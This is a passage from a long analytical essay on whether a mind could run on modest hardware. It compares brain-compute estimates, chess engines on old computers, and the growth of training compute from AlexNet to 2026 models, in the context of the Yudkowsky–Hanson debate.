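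Comparisons with the visual cortex are less clear because the result depends on the program chosen. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, names the objects in photographs about as accurately as people do, and would need roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten images a second. The blog post *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* instead compares V1, the first visual area of the cortex, with a much larger network, CoAtNet-7, which needs 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at the same rate. V1 has 0.3% of the brain's neurons and 1% of its volume, so its share of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is between 3 × 10¹¹ and 10¹². EfficientNet-B2 uses 30 to 100 times less than that, and CoAtNet-7 uses 26 to 87 times more.

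Neither network does what V1 does. According to the blog post, the eye has 120 million rods, whereas the network receives a quarter of a million pixels. People also combine many glances into one scene, judge depth and follow movement. But naming objects requires several visual areas besides V1, so counting V1 alone makes the brain look more efficient than it is. These errors work in opposite directions and nobody knows their size, but only an enormous error could turn any of these comparisons into a factor of 250,000.

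Efficiency in vision may not extend to the rest of the brain. Vision is where one would least expect waste, because animals have depended on their eyes for hundreds of millions of years, and Moravec himself thought that the retina might do more computing for its size than average nerve tissue. Cannell replies that the visual areas are ordinary cortex, which learns to see because it receives signals from the eyes and can learn to process sound if it receives signals from the ears. If one piece of cortex learns to see efficiently, he argues, the learning algorithm is efficient in general.

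Arithmetic is a counterexample, because people learn it with the same cortex and are very bad at it. A learning algorithm can evidently be good at recognising patterns but very wasteful at exact multi-step calculation. Scientific work involves both, but an AI could leave the exact calculation to ordinary software, as scientists already do. The rest is mostly judgement, such as noticing that one problem resembles another, and is the part most like vision.

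### Cannell on physical limits

Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, made the most detailed case that evolution made the brain efficient. He started from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit. A real computer needs more, because a signal with only that much energy is wrong almost half the time. It also loses energy along every wire. Cannell calculated that the brain's wiring needs 0.1 to 1 watt and its synapses about the same, compared with the roughly 10 watts the brain uses. He concluded that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy-efficiency limit for a conventional computer of its size.

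Cannell also explained the slowness of neurons by the limits on energy. A machine with as many working parts as a brain, running a thousand times as fast, would use 10 kilowatts, and one running at the speed of a modern chip would use 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the sun. With a fixed supply of energy, a designer has to choose between a small, fast memory and an enormous, slow one, and Cannell thought the enormous one was more powerful. People recognise complicated scenes in a dozen to a hundred steps, and he concluded from this hundred-step rule, contrary to Yudkowsky, that the brain has found nearly the shortest sequence that works.

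Physicists have disputed the energy figures. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (Open Philanthropy, 2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near the limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (Open Philanthropy, 2020), Wolpert noted that a neuron uses very complicated machinery just to pass one bit along a fibre, although he thought that some other processes in cells are very efficient. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that human nerve fibres may be at or close to a different physical limit, on how small they can be.

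*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replied to Cannell. Its main objections are that a computer can in principle recover much of the energy that represents a bit, and that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. By this estimate, multiplying two 8-bit numbers needs less than a ten-thousandth of the energy that Cannell assumed. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which do not recover the energy, and agreed that he should say so more consistently.

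The dispute over how efficient neurons are doesn't matter for old desktops, which plug into the wall and are limited by speed and memory. A brain with perfectly efficient neurons would still waste nearly all of its computation if it ran a bad algorithm. A solar-powered calculator uses less than a thousandth of a watt to multiply large numbers faster than almost any person can, and it doesn't need transistors more efficient than neurons to do so. One commenter compared the brain to a bird, which flies a long way on few calories but cannot cross the Atlantic as quickly as a plane.

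Cannell was aware of the distinction. In his essay, he explicitly leaves aside the efficiency of methods that people learn, such as those they use to discover new physics, and he concedes in a note that the brain is probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers. A critic commenting on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* called his arguments about software far weaker than those about hardware. In a separate exchange in the comments, Cannell described his software argument as "softer and less quantitative", but thought his successful predictions about deep learning supported it.

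Cannell bases his one argument about algorithms on the edge detectors that neural networks develop in their first layer when trained on photographs. These resemble the ones in V1, though nobody programs them in. He takes this as a sign that evolution and engineering, two very different searches, have arrived at the same nearly optimal solution. Some of his readers objected that brains and neural networks could both be orders of magnitude less efficient than a method nobody has found. Edge detectors may be the best thing for a network to learn even if a network is not the most efficient way to see. Engineers also took the idea of neural networks from the brain, so the two searches were not independent.

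Some evidence also suggests that the cortex is less efficient than neuroscientists had assumed. Many believed that it uses sparse coding, in which only a few neurons are active at a time and each contributes something different. Purdue University's *Think the brain is always efficient?* (2021) describes a study of many cortical regions in which activity that looked sparse by the usual measures was significantly correlated. Some neurons were apparently repeating part of what others had signalled. But repetition protects against errors when the components are unreliable, and the article suggests that it may have survived evolution because it is useful. The finding gives no reason to expect efficiency gains of a factor of thousands.

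### Learning from less data

The brain's clearest advantage over existing AI is that it learns from far fewer words. Cannell estimated that a person encounters about 10 billion words by the age of 64, a generous figure that assumes five words every second, day and night. He put GPT-3's training data at about 100 billion words and expected such a model to need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to reach human performance.

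Alibaba later trained Qwen3, a language model released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or 2,700 times Cannell's figure for a lifetime. The ratio overstates how much better people are at learning, because such a model also learns far more facts and languages than any person knows. But the gap is still large, since people learn to speak and reason well from a tiny fraction of that amount of text.

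Cannell thought the gap might come partly from the senses. People see and touch the things that words refer to, and he estimated that they take in about 10¹⁵ bits in a lifetime. But most of this data is repetitive, because a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Children born blind receive far less data and still learn to talk.

Cannell thought that AI had caught up with humans in how efficiently it learns games, but he made an arithmetic error. He calculated that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess, reached champion level after 4 million positions, or 40,000 games, about as many as a professional plays in ten years. His method, which multiplies 100,000 rounds of training by 4,000 positions each, gives 400 million positions, or about 4 million games, a hundred times as many as the professional plays.

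Brains also use orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems for a lifetime of learning and adaptation, according to Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*. This difference reflects efficient hardware as well as good algorithms, so it is weaker evidence about the brain's algorithm than the difference in data is.

All this is hard to reconcile with the view that evolution produced a poor learning algorithm, since after decades of work people have not built one that learns language from as little text as a person does. But if the brain's surplus synapses mainly help it learn from less data, an adult's brain is larger than its knowledge requires. Someone could then copy that knowledge into a much smaller system, as engineers do when they train a large network and compress it.

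Carl Shulman has suggested another reason why the brain may be too big. Researchers have measured how a language model's performance depends on its size and the amount of training data. By their formula, a model as large as the brain should be trained for millions of years, far longer than a human life. If so, a smaller brain that learned for longer could do equally well, and a computer's training isn't limited by a lifespan. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that the formula applies to the cortex. He has good reason, because the formula also implies that a model trained on only 10 billion words would predict text worse than GPT-3 however large it was, so the formula does not describe how people learn from so little.

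Both explanations for an oversized brain imply that a smaller system could do the same work either once the learning is done or with much more learning. A small computer might therefore be able to run a mind that it could not have trained.

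## How well modern chess programs play on old computers

Chess is the clearest test of how far better software can make up for slow hardware. A chess program, or engine, tries out possible moves and replies and scores the positions they lead to. In the Elo rating system, the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result. A player 200 points ahead should score about 76%, and one 400 points ahead about 91%. Garry Kasparov's rating was about 2,850 when Deep Blue beat him in 1997.

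### Stockfish on a 486

In August 2020, a blogger who writes as hippke estimated how well Stockfish 8, the 2016 version of a free engine, would play on older machines. He simulated slower computers on a modern PC by limiting how many positions the engine could examine, since a computer half as fast examines half as many in the same time. He ran about 10,000 games between Stockfish and either slowed-down copies of itself or older engines, which gave him a rating for each speed. He then used published benchmarks to convert each speed to MIPS, and then to the year when such processors came out.

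At full speed, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. At the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common PC chip in 1997, its rating was still about 3,000, so with this program IBM would not have needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level at about 70 MIPS, the speed of a 100 MHz 486 from 1994.

Engines of the time did not reach that level on ordinary PCs until about 2006, twelve years after the 486. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they become about 250 times faster in twelve years. This is close to hippke's estimate of the hardware overhang in chess, which was ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of computing.

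MIPS are a poor guide to chess speed, so in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) he repeated the test using Stockfish's measured speed on old PCs. His new graph shows Stockfish reaching Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, but his own measurements suggest an earlier date. The table below combines the speeds he lists with the ratings he found for each number of positions, with some interpolation. The rating list he used allows an average of 22.5 seconds per move, whereas Kasparov and Deep Blue had about three minutes.

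| Machine | Positions per second | Rating at 22.5 seconds per move | Rating at 3 minutes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386, 33 MHz, 1989 | 1,000 | about 2,550 | about 3,000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz, 1995 | 6,200 | about 2,980 | about 3,200 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz, 1999 | 127,000 | about 3,250 | over 3,300 |

At the faster pace, the program's rating on the 1995 Pentium is already above Kasparov's, which fits the first test better than the second. At championship pace, its rating is higher than his even on the 386. The dates are therefore uncertain by several years, and hippke warned that the speeds he matched to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few.

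All these comparisons assume that a rating earned against engines means the same as one earned against people, but the two can differ widely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) cites a neural network that was rated 2,895 against people in fast online games and 2,299 in a tournament among engines.

### Old engines on new computers

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a good set of tests running old chess programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. He wanted to distinguish software improvements that help on computers of any speed, including old ones, from those that help only because programmers have adapted their software to bigger computers.

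In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke ran Rebel 6, a 1990s engine, against a current Stockfish on a modern PC. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. This shows that Rebel was much weaker, but because it never won or drew, the result can't be used to calculate how much extra speed it would need to match Stockfish.

Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, good PC processors became only about eight times faster at running Stockfish. An eightfold increase in speed closed 30% to 50% of the gap between the two versions, depending on the ratings used, so the estimated contribution of better algorithms was the other 50% to 70%. The tests used only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less. Stockfish 13 also scores positions with a small neural network, which the 2013 version did not have.

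Christiano used hippke's data to look further back, at Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. Stockfish 8 could have won it with about a fiftieth of the computing that Fritz used. Modern hardware would have let Fritz win for far less than a thousandth of what its computing cost at the time, so by this measure hardware progress mattered more than software progress. But Christiano thought software looked far more important for reaching the 2015 level of play, because nobody could realistically give the old programs enough computing to reach it.

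The answers differ partly because extra speed helps less and less. In hippke's second test, the first halving of Stockfish's computing lowered its rating by 14 points and the last lowered it by 335. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) likewise found that steady improvement took exponential growth in computing in several fields, including chess and Go. An old engine on a modern PC already gains little from extra speed, so it would need an enormous increase to make up a few hundred points.

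The other reason is that a better search method saves more work the deeper a program looks. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an old engine does six times as much work for each further move it looks ahead, while a new one discards bad moves sooner and does only three times as much. To look six moves ahead, the old engine examines 46,656 positions and the new one 729, which is 64 times fewer. To look twelve moves ahead, they examine about 2.2 billion and 530,000, so the new engine's advantage grows to a factor of 4,096 without any change to either program.

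Slow machines search less deeply, so they gain less from the new method. New software can match the old level of play with a fiftieth of the computation. This saving is the relevant figure for the claim about old computers, and it probably shrinks on machines older than Fritz's. In his first test, hippke found that the gap between Stockfish and the engines of the day narrowed in the era of the 386. He guessed that no future engine would increase the saving on old machines beyond a factor of 1,000.

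### What the 486 would have lacked

The 2020 test gave Stockfish 1 GB of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. Most of that memory stores positions the engine has already examined, so that it doesn't analyse them twice. Playing at Kasparov's level requires far less storage, because Stockfish 8 examines fewer than 100,000 positions per move at that level, and these would take up less than 2 MB at 16 bytes each. Stockfish's own guide recommends only 16 MB for very fast games on a modern PC. By hippke's estimate, correcting for memory would shorten the ten years by less than a year.

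The choice of engine matters more. Data from an earlier experiment with Houdini 3, another strong engine, suggest that it needs to search about four times as many positions as Stockfish 8 to play at Kasparov's level. Engines built around large neural networks also lose more strength on slow hardware. Leela Chess Zero, the best known, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 at the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium, and the larger networks would not fit in that machine's memory.

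Some of the error instead understates how well modern programs could play on old computers. Stockfish's developers want to win tournaments on fast computers, and hippke thought nobody optimises engines for very low speeds. A programmer who rewrote Stockfish for a 486 might make it a few times faster.

The old machine would also have been far too slow for the computing that went into developing the program. Stockfish's developers accept a change only after the new version does well enough in tens of thousands of test games on a shared system called Fishtest. By June 2026, according to Wikipedia's article *Stockfish (chess)*, the system had played over 10 billion games and used more than 20,200 years of processor time. Judging by hippke's speeds, a 1995 Pentium examines about 700 times fewer positions per second than one core of a good 2021 processor, so the same work would have taken it millions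 of years.

Stockfish 8 benefited from only the first few years of this testing. Later versions depend on even more computing, since Stockfish's developers now train its neural networks on over 100 billion positions that Leela has evaluated. The experiments concern only the computing needed to run the programs, and a 486 that can run Stockfish 8 could still have been useless for developing it.

### McCarthy's prediction about chess

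McCarthy was right that human-level chess programs would eventually need far less computation. The table compares four programs, using Moravec's figure of 16,000 instructions per position for Deep Blue and 22.5 seconds per move for Stockfish.

| Program | Positions per move | Computation per move |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 36 billion | 6 × 10¹⁴ instructions |
| Stockfish 8, slowed to Kasparov's level | about 80,000 | 1.6 × 10⁹ instructions |
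| Small neural network with a short search, 2026 | 1,000 | about 8 × 10¹¹ operations |
| Large neural network without search, 2026 (weaker) | 1 | 7.6 × 10⁹ FLOP |

However, Stockfish saved this computation in a different way from the one McCarthy expected. It still searches whole positions instead of dividing them up as people do, and it improved through thousands of small tested changes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no sudden jump in the ratings of the best programs between 1984 and 2018 of the kind one missing idea might have caused. The largest increase, in 2008, was worth about four years of ordinary progress and came when the testers introduced faster computers and a new program at the same time.

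Neural networks that play without searching are closer to what McCarthy had in mind, because they recognise good moves directly from the position. The network that rated 2,895 against people comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper, and scores each legal move without looking any further ahead. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger network that processes the position once and picks a move. It rated 2,374 on the scale where DeepMind's network rated 2,299. People often call such networks grandmaster-level, but Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master" because nobody has tested the networks in games at the slow pace of serious human tournaments.

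Evaluating a single position with Monroe and colleagues' network takes nearly five times as many operations as the slowed-down Stockfish uses for a whole move, and a player that relied on one such evaluation per move would probably be weaker. The network also has 191 million weights, far too many to fit in a 486's memory.

These networks also learned their skill from programs that search. DeepMind trained its network to imitate Stockfish 16, while Monroe and colleagues used games in which Leela had examined 600 positions before every move. Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve on imitation by having a network of this kind play against itself without search. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength hardly changed.

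Search still makes small networks much stronger. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a network with 6.3 million weights from scratch in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Without search, the network rated about 1,660, the level of an ordinary club player. It reached about 2,900 with 1,000 searches per move and 3,251 with 100,000. At 1,000 searches per move, it examines about 80 times fewer positions than Stockfish 8 needs to play at Kasparov's level, but it does roughly 500 times as much computation because each position passes through the whole network.

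A fast, carefully tuned search is the method found so far that needs the least computation to play chess like a world champion. Programmers have greatly reduced the computation needed, but their programs still rely on search.

### What chess can show about general intelligence

Chess is the best evidence that a small computer can match a great human mind at a difficult task. By the conversion formula, a 70 MIPS machine does about 10⁸ FLOP/s, a millionth of Byrnes's upper figure for the brain. Even if Kasparov used only a thirtieth of his brain on chess, as Moravec supposed, Stockfish 8 on such a machine matches him with roughly one thirty-thousandth of the computation. The claim requires a 1996 Pentium to do everything the brain does with 250,000 times less computation, so the saving in chess is not absurdly far from what is needed.

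The strength of modern chess programs on old computers also weakens Moravec's use of Deep Blue to support his estimate of the brain's power. The right program can play as well as Kasparov with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computation, so the speed Deep Blue needed is better evidence of how efficient its program was than of how powerful Kasparov's brain was.

Chess suits small computers unusually well. The rules are short, every position is fully visible, and playing well is largely a matter of exact calculation, which chips do far better than neurons. Stockfish 8 also requires very little stored knowledge, so its success doesn't answer the objection that a general mind needs more knowledge than an old computer's memory can hold.

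A commenter on Christiano's proposal objected that chess is a poor sample of all problems, because researchers study it for its long, steady and easily measured progress. At one extreme, better software can save almost nothing in adding whole numbers, because the obvious method is already close to the best. At the other, the commenter wrote, a single paper can cut the computing a problem needs by 20 orders of magnitude. Christiano knew of very few such cases among problems that anyone already cared about. He expected AI that helps with research to resemble chess more than arithmetic, and thought forecasters should gather the same kind of data from many fields. Another commenter pointed him to a comparison of programs for a standard problem in logic, in which 20 years of better algorithms had helped at least as much as 20 years of better hardware.

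Programs with broad abilities have so far been much less efficient at chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported in April that its authors knew of no language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words, when Stockfish was rated 3,652. Such models can discuss almost any subject, but they use vastly more computing power than a 486 has and still play worse than Stockfish 8 would on one. A general mind could run Stockfish when it needed to play chess, as people do, and that would take little computing, but most of what people do has no equivalent of Stockfish.

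## Could the algorithm have been found and trained without large computers?

Chess programs run easily on an old computer, but developing them took thousands of years of processor time. Whether large computers were needed for development is also a question, on a larger scale, for language models, the first programs with abilities nearly as broad as a person's. The history of these models is mostly about how they were discovered and trained, which McCarthy and Yudkowsky left out of their claims.

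### From AlexNet to the models of 2026

People usually date modern deep learning to September 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to name objects in photographs. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and all five of AlexNet's were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Most of its design was old. Since the 1980s, researchers had trained networks by passing errors back through the layers and built networks that apply the same small detector to every part of an image. But AlexNet's creators at the University of Toronto wrote code to train it on two gaming graphics cards, which let them use a much bigger network and still finish in about a week.

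*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* treats this as an almost exact case of what Hanson had described, in which cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously. AlexNet also relied on the contest's 1.2 million labelled photographs, which came from a collection begun only a few years earlier. Someone with AlexNet's design in 1995 would have lacked both the photographs and the computer.

The computing used for training then grew much faster than chips improved. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covers 121 notable systems built between 1952 and 2022. Before deep learning, training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months, roughly in line with progress in chips. Afterwards it doubled every 4 to 9 months, because developers also bought more chips and ran them for longer. Doubling every six months from 2012 to 2020 comes to a 65,000-fold increase.

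According to *Trends in AI*, a page of statistics from the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the largest runs grew a billionfold in 13 years.

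Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He credited better algorithms for many of the recent gains. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply there pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

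Companies with enormous computing fleets built the AI systems that solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. OpenAI's total was about 17 times what it had been two years earlier. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so each of these fleets is hundreds of thousands of times as fast as the best supercomputer of 2008. The totals include chips used to answer customers' questions, and they don't show how much computing any one proof needed.

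### What the fastest computer of 2008 could have trained

Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, had a top speed of 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens of text. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, so the total is

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Roadrunner would have needed 185 million seconds for this, or nearly six years.

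GPT-2, from 2019, has 1.5 billion weights and learned from 40 GB of text, or roughly 10 billion tokens. Its training compute is less certain because OpenAI didn't publish how many times the model went through the text. If it did so 20 times, training took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 12 days on Roadrunner.

These times assume that the machine runs at full speed, which never happens. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that the main stage of training uses 15% to 35% of the chips' full speed. At that efficiency, GPT-2 would have taken five to twelve weeks and GPT-3 17 to 39 years. But Roadrunner's rating is for the high-precision arithmetic that physicists need. Its main chips were about twice as fast at lower precision, which is good enough for neural networks, so these times might be half as long.

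The table extends the calculation to other systems and to the Core i7 desktop of 2008, with every machine running at full speed. It includes the large version of the first transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Nearly all of today's language models use this network design. The row for a human childhood assumes that the brain does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

| What the computer has to train | Training compute, FLOP | Roadrunner, 2008 | Core i7 desktop, 2008 |
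|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 minutes | 4 months |
| First transformer, large version, 2017 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 4 hours | 15 years |
| GPT-2, 2019 | about 1.8 × 10²¹ | 12 days | 1,100 years |
| A human childhood of 20 years | 6.3 × 10²² | 14 months | 40,000 years |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 6 years | 200,000 years |
| A model at Anthropic's 10²⁶ limit, 2026 | 10²⁶ | 1,900 years | 63 million years |
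| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 9,300 years | 320 million years |

A government laboratory could therefore have trained GPT-2 in 2008 if anyone had known how, but it would have had almost no chance of training GPT-3. AlexNet could have been trained on a good desktop that same year, four years before it won the ImageNet contest, though each attempt would have taken four months.

### A childhood and a training run

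If the brain does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, as Byrnes thinks, it does 6.3 × 10²² FLOP in its first twenty years. GPT-3's training took five times as much, and Grok 4's about 8,000 times as much. With Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain does twice as many FLOP in those twenty years as GPT-3's training took, but Grok 4's training still took about 800 times as many as the brain.

The best evidence that a mind can be trained with far less computation than AI companies' methods use is that a twenty-year-old can learn to do an engineer's job, which GPT-3 could not do. If someone in 2008 had known the brain's learning algorithm and been able to run it at one FLOP for each FLOP of the brain, the Roadrunner supercomputer would have had enough arithmetic speed to take an AI through a whole childhood in 14 months.

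The comparison has two problems. First, a child learns by acting in the world and seeing what happens. The programmers couldn't have made the world run 17 times faster, so they would have needed recordings or a good simulation. Second, the child starts with a brain that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to design. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, so it can't contain much of what an engineer knows, but evolution's search for the design was a kind of discovery compute that the 6.3 × 10²² FLOP figure leaves out.

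With a learning method as efficient as the brain's, the 2008 desktop would need 40,000 years to do one childhood's worth of learning. To finish in twenty years, it would need a method 2,000 times as efficient.

### Why training costs so much more than running

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* puts the ratio of training to a year of running at about 20 for a human engineer and several hundred million for AI. The gap is still a puzzle, and Byrnes offered little explanation beyond supposing that the algorithms are different.

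Simple arithmetic on language models narrows the gap somewhat. Running a model takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, and training takes six. The ratio of training computation to a year's running computation therefore depends only on how much text the model learns from and how much it processes in a year. A copy of GPT-3 running continuously at ten tokens a second would process 315 million tokens in a year. Its 300 billion training tokens equal about 950 years of that output, and each took three times as much computation, so the ratio is about 2,900. For Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion tokens, it is about 340,000. For the ratio to reach 300 million, a model would have to learn from nearly 900 times as much text as Qwen3. Karnofsky was describing a future human-level AI, and he apparently expected its training to be far larger than any done by 2023.

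The ratio therefore mainly measures experience. A person needs twenty years of experience to become competent, while a language model needs the equivalent of thousands or hundreds of thousands of years. Part of the difference is due to breadth, since a language model learns many languages and professions instead of one.

The other explanations concern the brain's size. Byrnes had another objection to Shulman's idea that people die long before they could fully train such a large network. Someone millions of years short of enough practice should presumably keep improving, but people's skills tend to level off. He admitted that other effects of ageing make this hard to judge. If the brain is instead oversized because extra connections let it learn from less data, this would lower the ratio both by increasing the computation needed for each year of running and by shortening the training.

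Byrnes thought the true ratio mattered less for regulation than one might expect. Even if only a few companies could afford the training, he expected the trained weights to leak eventually, and adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one.

### How the 2008 debate looked fifteen years later

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) tries to score both men on predictions from about 700 pages of argument between 2008 and 2013. The test was who would have been more surprised by what happened, someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky.

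Overall, Hanson came out a little ahead of Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky won on Cyc, which achieved little, and narrowly on whether AI would arrive before brain emulation. Hanson won on two questions, whether AI projects could easily use each other's knowledge and whether they could easily use each other's improvements. Yudkowsky had expected the projects to be too different for either, but nearly everyone now uses neural networks, mostly transformers, and an improvement to one usually helps the others. The essay left open whether an AI needs the knowledge people have accumulated. AlphaGo Zero learned superhuman Go in 2017 without any human games, which Yudkowsky counted in his favour, but language models learn from a large share of everything people have written.

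Hanson's most important win was on computing. During the debate, Yudkowsky ranked the quality of minds above their size and speed, and he expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware". A reader who agreed with him would not have predicted eight years in which training compute doubled every six months and nearly every doubling helped. In the same passage, though, he wrote that he couldn't rule out a large agency running its AI project on huge amounts of hardware from the start.

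The essay's example of a frugal project is the start-up Keen Technologies, but it still had to buy a workstation that would supposedly have been the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2008 "by a wide margin". That is an exaggeration if the machine was Nvidia's DGX Station with four A100 chips, which together perform 1.2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, slightly fewer than Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008. Even so, a project considered frugal today has about as much computing power in one workstation as the best-equipped laboratory had then.

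The scoring seems fair as a judgement of what each man led his readers to expect. It doesn't test Yudkowsky's guess about desktops, because that was about an algorithm nobody has found. He acknowledged to Ngo that recent results came from people spending huge amounts on computing, but he blamed this on "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science".

This could be true, and it means that almost nothing human researchers do or fail to do would count against the desktop claim. It also makes the claim much less relevant in practice. Yudkowsky added that such limitations are often stable. If they are, the AI that people actually build will need large computers, even if a cleverer species could do without them.

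### Sending the papers back to 2008

A commenter on the essay thought it confused computing power with the work of figuring out how to use it. He imagined sending researchers in 2008 either a large supply of H100 chips or *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and some important later papers. He thought the papers would help far more, because researchers with only the chips would still need many years to reach GPT-3. They would spend most of that time thinking of experiments, writing code and studying the results. If they had the recipe for a small working model such as GPT-J, he expected them to have it running within a year.

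The arithmetic mostly supports him. GPT-J, from 2021, has 6 billion weights and was trained on about 400 billion tokens, which took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Roadrunner could have done that in 100 days at full speed, or in nine months to nearly two years at ordinary efficiency. A research group might not have needed Roadrunner. In 2008, a $650 gaming graphics card did about 930 billion FLOP/s, so some 1,800 of them would have matched Roadrunner's rated speed for $1.2 million. Each card had only 1 GB of memory, so engineers would have had to split the model across many cards and connect them well, but later papers explain how to do that too.

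A lack of text would not have been the obstacle either. In 2007, Google researchers built a language model for machine translation from two trillion tokens of web text, five times as many as GPT-J was trained on. Their method counted how often short word sequences occurred. It improved translations, but it could not have held a conversation, even on a faster computer, because the algorithm was inadequate.

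But the papers are partly a product of computing. The 2017 paper reports how well many variants of the design, with different sizes and settings, translated after training. By the table's figures, training the large version alone would have taken a 2008 desktop 15 years, and the researchers could not have known which variants were worth writing down until they had compared them. Sending the paper back to 2008 would give people the results of experiments that most of them could not have run.

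If the researchers of 2008 had been given every paper published by 2026, they would have known how to build a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but Roadrunner would have needed 1,900 years to train it. Newer methods need less computing for the same result, so they could probably have trained a better model than GPT-J, but they would still have spent the next decade waiting for hardware fast enough to train much larger models.

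The essayist admitted that he too would rather receive the paper than the chips, but he held to his main point and asked what important result anyone had achieved without a lot of computing. His opponent answered that people can't make the methods of 2010 work by adding chips, because learning how to scale a network up is itself an algorithmic advance. Both are probably right. The transformer was useless without the hardware to train it, and that hardware did little to improve older language models that counted word sequences.

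The same commenter argued that if Hanson were right, the best models would belong to whoever could spend the most on chips. In his view, any technology company with good researchers could raise enough money to compete. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the two models at the top of its index of AI capabilities were from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had used only about two-thirds as much computing as OpenAI at the end of 2025, while Meta's AI laboratory had nearly a million H100-equivalents but neither of the top models. Skill evidently matters a lot among companies that all have hundreds of thousands of chips, but this comparison can't show how much a skilled group could achieve with ten.

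### Training as a search for the program

Another defence of Yudkowsky, made by a commenter, is that training is a way of discovering the algorithm. On this view, a trained language model, including its weights, is an algorithm, and the large computer is only a brute-force way of finding it. Once found, it can run on a much smaller computer. The commenter pointed to language models that people were already running on laptops in 2023, and thought the question of computing was "more of a wash than a point for Hanson".

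The essay's author replied that the laptop models were much worse than the best ones and couldn't keep learning, which he considered a big part of intelligence. They also needed a 2023 laptop, whereas Yudkowsky had meant a mind as capable as a person's on a 2008 desktop. The commenter agreed that no such desktop could run a language model.

The reply is correct that the laptop models prove little, but the defence is correct that the computation needed to train a model should be kept separate from that needed to run it. A computer far too slow to train a model may still be able to run it. Training AlexNet on the 1996 Pentium would have taken 40 years, but naming the object in one photograph takes about 1.4 billion FLOP, or three or four seconds on the same machine. Naming it would really have taken longer, because AlexNet's 60 million weights would not have fitted in the Pentium's memory.

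Even under the search argument, finding the program took a large computer. The claim that a better search would not need one assumes that a better search exists. Human childhood suggests that it does, but nobody has yet written a program that implements one.

### How much computing goes into finding out what works

AI companies spend most of their research computing budgets on things other than the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, for generating training data and for models it never released. Final training took 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. These are shares of spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than a long training run, so the difference in FLOP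 is probably smaller.

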